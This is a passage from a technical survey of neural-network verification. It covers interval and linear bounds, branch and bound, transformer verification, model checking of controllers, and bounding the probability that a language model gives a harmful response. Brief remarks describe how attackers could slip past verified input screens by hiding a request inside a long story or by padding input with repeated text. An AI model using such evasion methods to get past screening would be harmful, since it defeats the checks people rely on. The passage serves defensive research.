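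Reluplex, an SMT solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, worked on networks of about that size. The 45 networks belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the original proofs and refutations took from seconds to days, and that some attempts never finished. The competition still uses the same properties, now as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many in about two seconds each.

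Faster hardware explains some of this, but the methods also changed. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes how researchers turned to abstract interpretation because exact solvers required so much computation. Tools that use abstract interpretation pass a whole set of inputs through the network and compute a set that contains every possible output, which makes them sound. They are incomplete because the computed set may also contain outputs the network can't produce, so they can fail to prove a property that holds.

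### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest set is an interval. A weighted sum reaches its upper limit when each number with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each number with a negative weight is at its lower limit. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the interval is enough.

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method cannot prove the property. As with the two identical neurons in the first section, the intervals do not record that both outputs depend on x.

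Linear relaxation keeps that information. Instead of two fixed numbers, each neuron gets two straight lines, one that it never exceeds and one that it never falls below. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. It is also what the mixed-integer encoding gives if a may take any value between 0 and 1, so this method is the exact encoding with the hard choice left out. With l = −1 and u = 1, the example gives

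ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

When the two are added, x cancels and y ≤ 1 remains. This proves the property, and here the bound happens to be exact.

CROWN, a widely used method of this type, works backwards from the output. It replaces each layer's values with lines in terms of the previous layer until only the network's inputs remain, then finds the largest value of the resulting line over the region. The lower lines can have any slope α between 0 and 1 and still give a valid bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe a common rule that sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if it is smaller, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Because every slope in the range gives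 a valid bound, the adjustment can stop at any point without making a proof unsound.

Several other tools use zonotopes, which describe a set as a centre plus or minus a list of directions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the tool CORA passes a zonotope through a nonlinear function by approximating the function with a line and adding an interval for the error. In the example, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4 and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. Their sum is 1/2 ± 1/2, so y again lies between 0 and 1.

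### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes even plain intervals sufficient. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second is exactly 0, so y ≤ 1. For x between −1 and 0, the two ReLUs swap ranges, so again y ≤ 1. Both halves satisfy the property, so it holds on the whole region.

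*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases. It takes one and computes bounds. If the bounds prove the property for that case, the verifier drops it. If the bounds show that every point in the case is a violation, the verifier stops and reports one. Otherwise, it splits the case and adds the parts to the list. The property is proved when the list is empty.

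A verifier can split the input region, as above, or split on a neuron, assuming that its input is positive in one case and negative in the other. Splitting the input region works well when the network has only a few inputs. An image has thousands, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons. These are the same two cases that the exact encoding uses, but the bounds can settle a case long before the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed.

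Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, work through an example with a two-input network, where a positive bound means the property holds. The first bound is −2.7, but this is a false alarm because the suspected counterexample doesn't violate the property when they run the network on it. They split on a neuron and get two cases with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, which also produce false alarms. After the next split, two of the cases have positive bounds and need no more work, but the case with a bound of −2 yields a real counterexample, which ends the search.

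Fukuda and colleagues' tool first checks the cases that seem most likely to contain a violation. On 552 image problems, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. The order matters most when the property is false, because proving a true property requires settling every case anyway.

### Finding a counterexample

Now suppose the property is y ≤ 0.9. The linear bound y ≤ 1 can neither prove nor disprove it. After a split at zero, the network computes exactly y = x on the positive half, so y is largest there at x = 1. Running the network on x = 1 gives y = 1, which exceeds 0.9, so the property is false.

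Many tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common technique is projected gradient descent, which starts from an input, repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and moves it back into the region whenever it leaves. From x = 0.3, the search would increase x until it reached 1.

The competition entry SuperSimple is a baseline that shows how much a verifier can do without splitting. It runs this search for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Some of the difference is due to SuperSimple taking part in fewer benchmarks, but the pattern fits the theory, since a single violating input is enough for a counterexample while a proof has to cover every input in the region.

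### What the tools can settle

α,β-CROWN's overall success rate of 94 percent in 2026 averages over very different problems. The table shows its results on seven of the competition's 24 main benchmarks.

| Network | Weights and biases | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Limits on the advisory in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
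| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings stay close to physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifier with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
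| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG-16, but left 77 of 200 unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region is linear there and never needs a split, so a large network can be easy if the region is small enough. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, although others let all 150,528 numbers in the image change. The Relusplitter benchmark makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose inputs can change sign.

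Developers can also train networks specifically to make robustness provable, as one did for the image classifiers in one benchmark. The smaller of two such networks classifies 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent stay correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. The wider network classifies 85.4 percent correctly, but the proved share was only 60.3 percent. Its true share of robust images could still be higher than the smaller network's, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the images for the wider network and 6.6 percent for the smaller one, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

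Most of the properties concern robustness, but one set requires that a larger input to a database component produce a larger output, and another requires that a drone's controller return the drone to a stable position. Until 2026, the competition's standard specification format could not describe several runs of the same network. The new version can, which matters for alignment because checking for equal treatment requires comparing two runs. One of the benchmarks written only in the new format tests whether the aircraft networks' outputs rise and fall consistently with their inputs, and four tools refuted all 50 of its properties.

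### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, a type of network that uses attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. With all the queries in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, this is

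softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. In an ordinary layer, a number that depends on the input is multiplied by a fixed weight, which is a linear operation. In QKᵀ, both numbers depend on the input, so the result is curved and no straight line or flat plane fits it exactly.

A verifier can still put a plane above the product. If q is at least q₁ and k is at most k₂, then (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying this out gives

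qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂.

For q and k between −1 and 1, the upper bound on the product qk is the plane q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1, but the plane gives 3. A second plane, −q + k + 1, gives exactly −1 there but is loose at the opposite corner. Liu and colleagues observe that the smaller of the two planes, A and B, is always a valid bound and can be written as A − ReLU(A − B). They then apply the usual straight-line bound for ReLU, which produces a weighted average of the two planes, and search for the best weights.

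They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. The perturbation moved one word's numerical representation, and for each of 1,400 tasks they looked for the largest distance at which they could prove that the classification stayed the same. With one layer, the new bounds were about as good as the older ones. With six, the new bounds covered distances up to 3.6 times as large. The gap grows with depth because loose bounds on one layer widen the range of inputs that must be considered at the next, so the errors build up.

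Softmax adds another difficulty because every weight depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. It shows how to find the lowest possible weighted average of fixed numbers, one per token, when a verifier knows only a range for each of the K scores. The paper proves that the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range, with the high ends going to the tokens with the smallest numbers. After sorting the tokens by these numbers, only K + 1 candidates need checking instead of 2ᴷ.

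In a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 46.5 to 92.5 percent, for pixel changes of up to 0.03. In a smaller version of the model that distinguished all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. An exact answer for softmax is not enough, because the scores depend on one another and their separate ranges do not capture that dependence. Branch and bound can recover some of it, but took 268 to 395 seconds per attempt in the tests, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the new method.

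The vision transformers in the competition are deliberately narrow and shallow, with only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's result should be treated with caution because the designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample.

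Results for language models are on a similar scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs for BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with about 4 million parameters. The proofs succeeded on 27 to 29 of 30 sentences, with perturbations of up to 0.002. In a separate test on an artificial transformer with 265,000 parameters, the paper's method took about 54 seconds per input and gave an output range 233 wide, compared with 1,142 for plain intervals.

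Work on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, has had a narrower aim. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes the model's normalisation, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and then verifies, on 1,280 prompts, a small mechanism for closing quotation marks. The paper states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. The model's behaviour on those prompts could also be checked by running it, so the proof is mainly useful for what it establishes about the mechanism.

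Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard implementations of these bounds must keep the weights and the coefficients of all the lines on a single graphics processor. They adapt techniques from training large models to spread the work over several processors. This should make it possible to process larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

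### Small regions mean more for images than for text

If every pixel value in an image is within 2/255 of its value in a photograph of a dog, the image still looks like that dog. An attacker could submit any of these images, after rounding the pixel values, and the network should give them all the same label.

There is nothing halfway between two words, so proofs for text put their region around a word's embedding, the fixed list of numbers that a language model uses to represent each token. Suppose a model represents "good" as (0.8, 0.3) and the nearest other word, "fine", as (0.7, 0.5). A proof that covers changes of up to 0.05 in each number covers infinitely many points, but the only word among them is "good". Someone who can only type text cannot reach the other points, so the proof adds nothing to a single test of the original sentence.

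With a limit of 0.2, the region includes "fine". It also includes many points that correspond to no word, and the property has to hold at those too. The bounds become looser, and the verifier may report a counterexample that nobody could type. Distance is also an unreliable guide to meaning. "Never share the password" and "Now share the password" differ in one word and require opposite behaviour, while two paraphrases may have no words in common.

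As Liu and colleagues say, a certified distance rules out synonym attacks within that distance, but it covers a particular synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies inside the region, which must be checked for each word. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* that swapping in a synonym can change a model's prediction, and they name toxicity detection as a case where this is a safety risk. Another option is to define the region by a list of allowed substitutes. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 9.8 million versions, few enough to test one by one on a small model, but the number grows fivefold with every additional word.

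One of the competition's two sentence classifiers decides whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot, and the other works on medical questions. For each sentence that should be recognised, the designers generated variants by changing letters, changing words or rephrasing it. They used a separate language model to convert the variants into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every variant they generated and any other phrasing that falls inside the box.

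This region has a clearer meaning than a small ball. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the final classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. That model could place a new paraphrase outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

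The designers suggest using verified classifiers of this kind to screen what users send to a larger model. An attacker would then have a strong incentive to write something unlike any listed variant, for example by hiding the request inside a long story. Such a prompt would fall far outside any small region around the original sentence.

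## Bounded model checking of networks that act over many steps

The proofs in the previous section cover a single run of a network. A network that steers a car runs repeatedly, and each action changes the input to its next run. An action that causes no immediate harm can still make a crash unavoidable a few seconds later. A proof about such a system therefore has to include the network's environment.

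### Unrolling the system

Let sₜ be the situation at step t, f(sₜ) the network's action, and E the rule that gives the next situation. The environment also contains things that the network does not control, such as wind, other drivers or a deliberate opponent. Write wₜ for what they do at step t, and W for the set of things they are able to do. One step is then

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, f(sₜ), wₜ), with wₜ in W.

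Unrolling means writing this equation out k times, with a fresh copy of the network each time, so that the situation after one copy becomes the input to the next. Adding the requirement that some situation be unsafe gives a version of the bounded model checking formula from the first section:

Init(s₀) ∧ s₁ = E(s₀, f(s₀), w₀) ∧ … ∧ sₖ = E(sₖ₋₁, f(sₖ₋₁), wₖ₋₁) ∧ (Unsafe(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Unsafe(sₖ)).

If E is simple enough, the chain amounts to one deep network, and a solver for single passes can handle it.

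The opponent's choices w₀ to wₖ₋₁ are free variables constrained only to lie in W, so the solver can use any values that lead to a violation. A solution gives every choice the opponent makes in a successful attack. If there is no solution, no opponent can cause a violation within k steps, even one that watches the system and reacts to it, because the formula already covers every sequence of choices such an opponent could make.

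### A drone in the wind

Suppose a drone should hover over a landing pad, and x is its distance from the pad in metres, negative on one side and positive on the other. Its controller is a network with two ReLUs,

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x),

which always equals −0.5x. At each step the drone moves by f(x), and the wind pushes it by some w between −1 and 1. The new position is x + f(x) + w, or

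x′ = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 1.

The drone starts between −1 and 1, and it is safe as long as |x| ≤ 1.9. If it can be up to r metres from 0 at one step, it can be up to 0.5r + 1 metres from 0 at the next. Starting from r = 1, the bound is 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375 metres after the first four steps, and 2 − 2⁻ᵏ metres after k steps.

A search to depth 3 finds no violation, because the drone gets no farther than 1.875 in three steps, which is within the limit. A search to depth 4 finds a violation in which the drone starts at x = 1, the wind blows at full strength in the same direction at every step, and the drone ends at 1.9375.

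The result at depth 3 was correct, but one cannot tell from it how much deeper to search. A search to depth 9 would find no violation with a limit of either 1.999 or 2 metres, even though the first limit is violated at depth 10 and the second is never violated. If every run ends within k steps, as when a task has a fixed time limit, a search to depth k that finds no violation is a full proof.

Searching deeper takes much more computation. The controller has two ReLUs, so k copies have 2k ReLUs and 4ᵏ combinations of cases, which is 256 at depth 4 and about a million at depth 10. Bound propagation takes much less computation per step, but its errors can build up from step to step, as they do from layer to layer.

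### Early experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, measured how many steps such searches could cover in one hour, using small controllers for a quadcopter, a satellite and a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The pendulum's angle and speed of rotation both started between −0.35 and 0.35 and had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The method divides the possible situations into polygons on which the network is linear. It can then compute exactly where each polygon goes in one step and start the next step from the result. The paper compares it with Reluplex, the 2017 solver, which had to start over for every depth.

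| Controller | Steps checked in one hour, Sotoudeh and Thakur | Steps checked in one hour, Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, where it found a violation | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum violation took about half an hour to find. A check that stopped at 50 steps would have missed it, because the controller first fails at step 51. The quadcopter and satellite controllers may also fail after steps 25 and 13, respectively. These were easy cases because all three systems have only two state variables and their models include no wind or other disturbance.

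Other researchers tried general-purpose model checkers on small classifiers. These networks decide only once, so the steps are either steps of a computer program or choices of noise. In *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019) unrolled the loops in the code that runs a network on a graphics processor. The network had three layers and recognised vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images. Fourteen experiments averaged about 19 hours each, and the longest took 63. The tool produced 28 images that the network misclassified, and the researchers confirmed all of them by running the network separately.

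Sena and colleagues say the tool is slow because it represents numbers bit by bit, as the computer stores them. The advantage is that it accounts for rounding, which most network verifiers ignore. However, the tool replaced one function in the network with a table of approximate values, so the separate check was necessary.

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) applies the model checker nuXmv to a network with 20 hidden neurons that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes. Naseer and colleagues allowed noise in whole percentages and reduced the range until the checker found no misclassification, at plus or minus 11 percent. The result covers only the test samples that the network classified correctly without noise, and it does not cover fractional noise such as 10.5 percent. Five measurements with 23 possible noise levels each have about 6.4 million combinations,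 few enough to run through the network one by one, but they warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with noise. The methods in the previous section avoid this growth by treating a whole range of inputs at once, which also covers the values in between.

### Proofs for any number of steps

In the drone example, an inductive invariant can prove that the drone always stays within its limit. Suppose the limit is 2 metres. If |x| ≤ 2 at some step, then at the next step |x′| ≤ 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. The drone starts within 1 metre, so it stays within 2 metres at every step, whatever the wind does. The proof covers a single step, so it requires only one copy of the network.

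The same calculation fails for 1.9, since 0.5·1.9 + 1 = 1.95. Here the property is false, but a true property can also fail the one-step check, as "s is not 5" did for the counter in the first section.

One remedy is k-induction, which assumes that the property P has held for k states in a row:

P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ) ∧ Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ⇒ P(sₖ₊₁).

The sequence may start anywhere, including in states that the system never reaches. A bounded search separately confirms that P holds in the first k states of every real run. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. For the counter, k = 2 is enough. The counter can reach 5 only from 4, and it could reach 4 only from 3, but from 3 it returns to 0. No sequence of three states ends in 5, so the property always holds, and the proof doesn't require finding the stronger condition "s lies between 0 and 3".

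A larger k rules out more of these false alarms but requires more copies of the network. The check above fails for every k if the system can stay in an unreachable state for any number of steps and then move to a bad one.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that alternates between a bounded search, which can refute a property, and k-induction, which can prove it. If neither succeeds, the tool raises k by one and repeats both steps until time runs out.

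The main example was Aurora, a network with 48 hidden neurons that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Its input describes the effects of its last ten decisions. One requirement is that if conditions remain excellent, Aurora eventually raises the sending rate. To prove it, the tool looked for k consecutive decisions under excellent conditions, none of which raises the rate. It established within seconds that no such sequence exists for k = 2. So at least one of any two consecutive decisions under excellent conditions must raise the rate, however long the connection lasts. The tool needed k = 5 and about four and a half hours to prove the opposite requirement, that Aurora eventually lowers the rate when conditions remain poor.

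These proofs also depend on the formula correctly expressing the intended property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that the whiRL papers encoded an Aurora property incorrectly and that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake.

The tool also produced an unrequested result about DeepRM, a network that assigns jobs to a group of computers. An earlier version of whiRL had found cases where DeepRM tried to start a job although no computer was free. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever all the queued jobs are identical, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, no matter how busy the computers are. The counterexamples were therefore DeepRM's normal behaviour in that situation, though testers could easily have mistaken them for rare errors.

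### Searching for an invariant

When k-induction fails or takes too long, a tool can look for a stronger condition instead. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz did this for recurrent networks in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps some numbers in memory between pieces. Their smallest example has a single memory value m, which starts at 0, and at each step computes

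m′ = ReLU(m + x), with x between −3 and 3.

To check whether m′ can reach 16 within five steps, unrolling would need five copies of the network. RnnVerify instead looks for a number α such that m ≤ α·(t − 1) at every step t. With α = 3, the condition holds at the start and continues to hold because each step adds at most 3. At step 5, m is at most 12 and m′ at most 15, so m′ cannot reach 16.

In this simple case the tool finds α by binary search. If a step can break the condition, α is too small, and if the condition holds but does not imply the property, α is too large. Each check uses one copy of the network, with the memory as an extra input that can take any value the condition allows.

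On a small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling produced no answer in 24 hours. On six larger networks of about 220 neurons each, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness properties and left the rest undecided. It did worse on longer inputs. The limit α·(t − 1) keeps rising with time, whereas the real memory values usually level off. Using this limit also requires knowing the maximum number of steps in advance.

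Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, remove that restriction for some newer networks. They study state-space models such as Mamba, which can process text of any length while storing only a fixed quantity of numbers. In Mamba, each stored number h changes by the rule h′ = a·h + u, where a lies between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on the text. This is the drone's equation with different letters. If a is fixed and |u| ≤ r, then

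|h| ≤ r / (1 − a)

is an inductive invariant. For the drone, it gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Xie and Alanwar extend the formula to cases where a also varies within a range, and to several layers.

This matters for safety because attackers can place long passages of text in front of the part that a model is supposed to judge. The new bounds cover a passage that repeats any number of times, even if the attacker changes each copy differently within set limits. The computation required does not depend on the number of copies. On one task, small minGRU models, which are of a related type, classified over 80 percent of unaltered documents correctly after training with this bound. The share of documents with a proof for any number of repetitions was within a few percentage points of the share with a proof for the document alone. Mamba did less well, with accuracy below 78 percent in two of three training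 runs.

A repeated passage is still a narrow kind of attack. The method also applies to passages that combine words from a given list in any order, but in the tests the resulting bounds were useful mainly when the list had only one entry.

Xie and Alanwar also show how simple intervals can fail on a stable system. In their example, the state is a point on a plane. Each step rotates it by 45 degrees, shrinks its distance from the centre by about 15 percent and adds a small disturbance. The point never gets further from the centre than about 4.7 times the largest disturbance. But intervals describe an upright square, and a rotated square only fits into a larger upright one. The computed square therefore grows by about 20 percent per step, and after 50 steps it extends about 23,000 times the largest disturbance. A disc keeps its shape when it rotates, so a verifier that uses discs gets a finite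 limit.

### What is possible now

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) combine several of these methods in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Their framework handles one or more agents with memory, in an environment that can respond in any way its model permits. A specification can require that an agent always stays in a safe area, or that it eventually reaches a target and remains there. They prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a system meets such a specification over a fixed number of steps, provided piecewise linear formulas describe the whole system. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case.

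Many individual cases are still provable. The framework uses three methods: unrolling, a search for inductive invariants, and a search for a run that returns to an earlier state. Such a run can repeat forever, so it is a finite counterexample to a claim that something eventually happens. In tests on standard reinforcement-learning environments, the framework was faster than earlier tools on every problem with a fixed number of steps, in some cases up to ten times faster. It also proved some properties for runs of any length.

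In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also repair controllers that fail. Their controllers divide the possible situations into a finite number of cells and take the same action throughout a cell, which makes each step easier to analyse. The verifier computes a set that contains every situation the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, that set is an inductive invariant and the search can stop.

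To repair a controller, the tool, ReachECO, goes back step by step from a violation until it finds a point where a different action would still have led to safety, and changes the controller there. Blocking only the last action before a violation worked for text in the second section, because a program can end a response at any point, but it may be too late for a car, which cannot stop at once if it is going too fast.

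In a cruise-control task, a car must not hit the one in front. ReachECO repaired and verified all five controllers for unlimited time, taking about 19 seconds per controller on average when given only the definition of a collision. The repaired controllers also scored higher on the task they were trained for. In another task, a car controller had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been a rare event that the samples missed or a false alarm caused by a loose bound, and Kresse and colleagues do not claim to know which.

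A proof for all time in under a minute is a large improvement on the hour-long searches of 2019, which covered a few dozen steps at most. But the systems are still small, and Kresse and colleagues name the extension to systems with more variables as the most important open problem. The search for repairs also takes much more computation when the fatal decision lies many steps back.

All these proofs also require an exact description of the environment. Engineers can write one for a car or a pendulum. For an AI agent that browses the web and sends emails, W would have to include every page and reply that anyone could write, and nobody has a formula for how people will react to its actions. The environment is simpler to describe for text generation by itself, because the rule for the next state is known exactly.

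## Checking the possible responses to one prompt

In text generation, the network supplies the probability of every possible next token. A verifier can therefore unroll the generation process as it unrolls a controller, while also tracking probabilities. The aim is to bound v(p), the probability that the oracle rejects a response to the prompt p.

### The generation tree

The possible responses to a prompt form a generation tree. It starts from the empty response and has a branch for every token that could come first, then a branch for every token that could follow, and so on. Each branch carries the probability of its token, and each path through the tree spells out one response. With a vocabulary V and responses of L tokens, the number of complete responses is

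|V|ᴸ.

Some recent models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁸³ responses of 16 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues point out that this number does not depend on the model's weights. The tree of possible responses is as large for a small model as for a big one with the same vocabulary, although each forward pass takes less compute.

Almost all of these responses have a negligible probability. Gross and colleagues ran several models on 153 prompts and found that, for Google's Gemma models, the three most likely next tokens had a combined probability of over 90 percent on average. A verifier can explore only the likely part of the tree and still calculate the total probability of the rest, because the probabilities of all continuations of a text add up to the probability of that text.

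Suppose one response to a prompt has probability 0.70, and the oracle accepts it. Another branch, with probability 0.20, splits into a safe response with probability 0.05 and a violating one with probability 0.15. Thousands of other first tokens share the remaining 0.10, none with more than 0.01, and the verifier doesn't explore them. The probability of a safe response is at least 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, if every unexplored response is a violation, and at most 0.85, if every one is safe. The probability of a violation, v(p), is therefore between 0.15 and 0.25.

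If the developer requires a safe response with probability at least 0.9, this prompt fails, whatever the unexplored part contains. If the requirement is 0.7, the prompt passes. Only a requirement between the two bounds, such as 0.8, would force the verifier to explore further. In general,

safe probability found ≤ 1 − v(p) ≤ 1 − violating probability found.

### What samples can establish

Sampling is the usual alternative. An evaluator generates n responses and counts the number x that the oracle rejects. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, turns this count into a lower limit a and an upper limit b on the risk. For 95 percent confidence, they are the solutions of

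Pr(at least x violations, if the risk is a) = 0.025
Pr(at most x violations, if the risk is b) = 0.025.

So a count as high as x would be implausible if the risk were below a, and a count as low as x would be implausible if the risk were above b.

When x = 0, the lower limit is always 0 and the upper limit is

b = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If a thousand sampled responses contain no violation, the upper limit on the risk of a violation is 0.0037. Lowering that limit below 0.001 takes about 3,700 responses without a violation. The lower limit stays at zero however many such responses are sampled, because a model with no risk would produce the same result. If the true risk is one in a million, a thousand samples will contain no violation 99.9 percent of the time.

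Nazeri and colleagues give an example using a single harmful prompt. At temperature 0.7 they saw no violations, so the interval's lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1 they saw four, and the interval jumped each time. More samples do not always narrow the interval. A 95 percent confidence interval can also fail to contain the true value, though this happens in at most one case in twenty.

Importance sampling makes rare violations easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that violates the rule more often. It samples from this version and multiplies the weight of each response y by

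(probability of y under the original model) / (probability of y under the unsafe version).

This correction makes the average an estimate of the original model's risk. The method can estimate risks of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no violation. The 500 samples may still miss a kind of violation that the original model produces but the unsafe version rarely does.

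Samples can also give bounds that hold with certainty if the evaluator can read the model's probabilities. In the example above, a single sample of the violating response proves that v(p) is at least 0.15, because that response has probability 0.15. Wadhwa and colleagues use a sampling verifier of this kind as a baseline for their own tool. But seventy percent of the samples in the example would be the same safe response, and each repeat takes as many forward passes as the first without improving the bounds. Searching the tree systematically avoids these repeats.

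### Cutting off the unlikely branches

LLMchecker, the tool by Gross and colleagues, builds the likely part of the tree as a Markov chain, a system of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Here, each state is the text so far. At each state, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen α or until it has k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single end state that represents everything it cut off, and it stops after L tokens.

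The user also supplies a function that turns each text into a whole number, such as a count of gendered words or a sentiment score from −100 to 100. Requirements then take the form of formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about such chains. For example,

P≤0.01 [ F violation ]

means that the probability of eventually reaching a violating text is at most 0.01. The letter F stands for "eventually", and G in the same place would mean "always".

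A program called a model checker computes the probability. Kapoor and colleagues, who build on LLMchecker, compute it by working backwards from the ends of the tree. A violating response gets the value 1 and a safe one gets 0. Every earlier text gets the average of its continuations' values, weighted by how probable each continuation is. In the example, the branch with probability 0.20 leads to a violation three times out of four, so its value is 0.75. The value of the whole tree is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, if the part the tool cut off counts as 0.

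The cut-off therefore makes 0.15 a lower bound on v(p), and the true value could be higher by as much as the probability that the tool discarded. If the limit of k tokens never comes into play, each step keeps at least a share α, and the finished tree keeps at least

αᴸ.

The guaranteed share shrinks quickly. In one of Gross and colleagues' experiments, α is 0.8 and L is 5, so the rule guarantees only that the tree contains at least 33 percent of the probability. In another, α is 0.6 and L is 10, and the guaranteed share is 0.6 percent. If the limit of k tokens applies, the share can be even smaller.

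How much this matters depends on the question. Given the first words of Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a probability of at least 0.33 of continuing with text very similar to the original, and Gemma-2B had a probability of at least 0.06. The bound of 0.33 is high enough to be informative. For the sentence opening "The player won because", LLMchecker computed a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B would use male-gendered words next and 0.0030 that it would use female-gendered ones. The discarded branches may have had a total probability of 0.67 or more, so these figures do not prove that the full model favours men. Computing these two probabilities took more than 13 hours, for continuations of only five tokens.

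A result of zero means that a decoding program with the same cut-off cannot produce a violation within L tokens, but the unrestricted model may still produce one. Similarly, the harmful probabilities from Kapoor and colleagues in the first section are lower bounds relative to the judge, so the high figure for Mistral-7B is evidence of risk, but the low figures for the other models do not establish safety.

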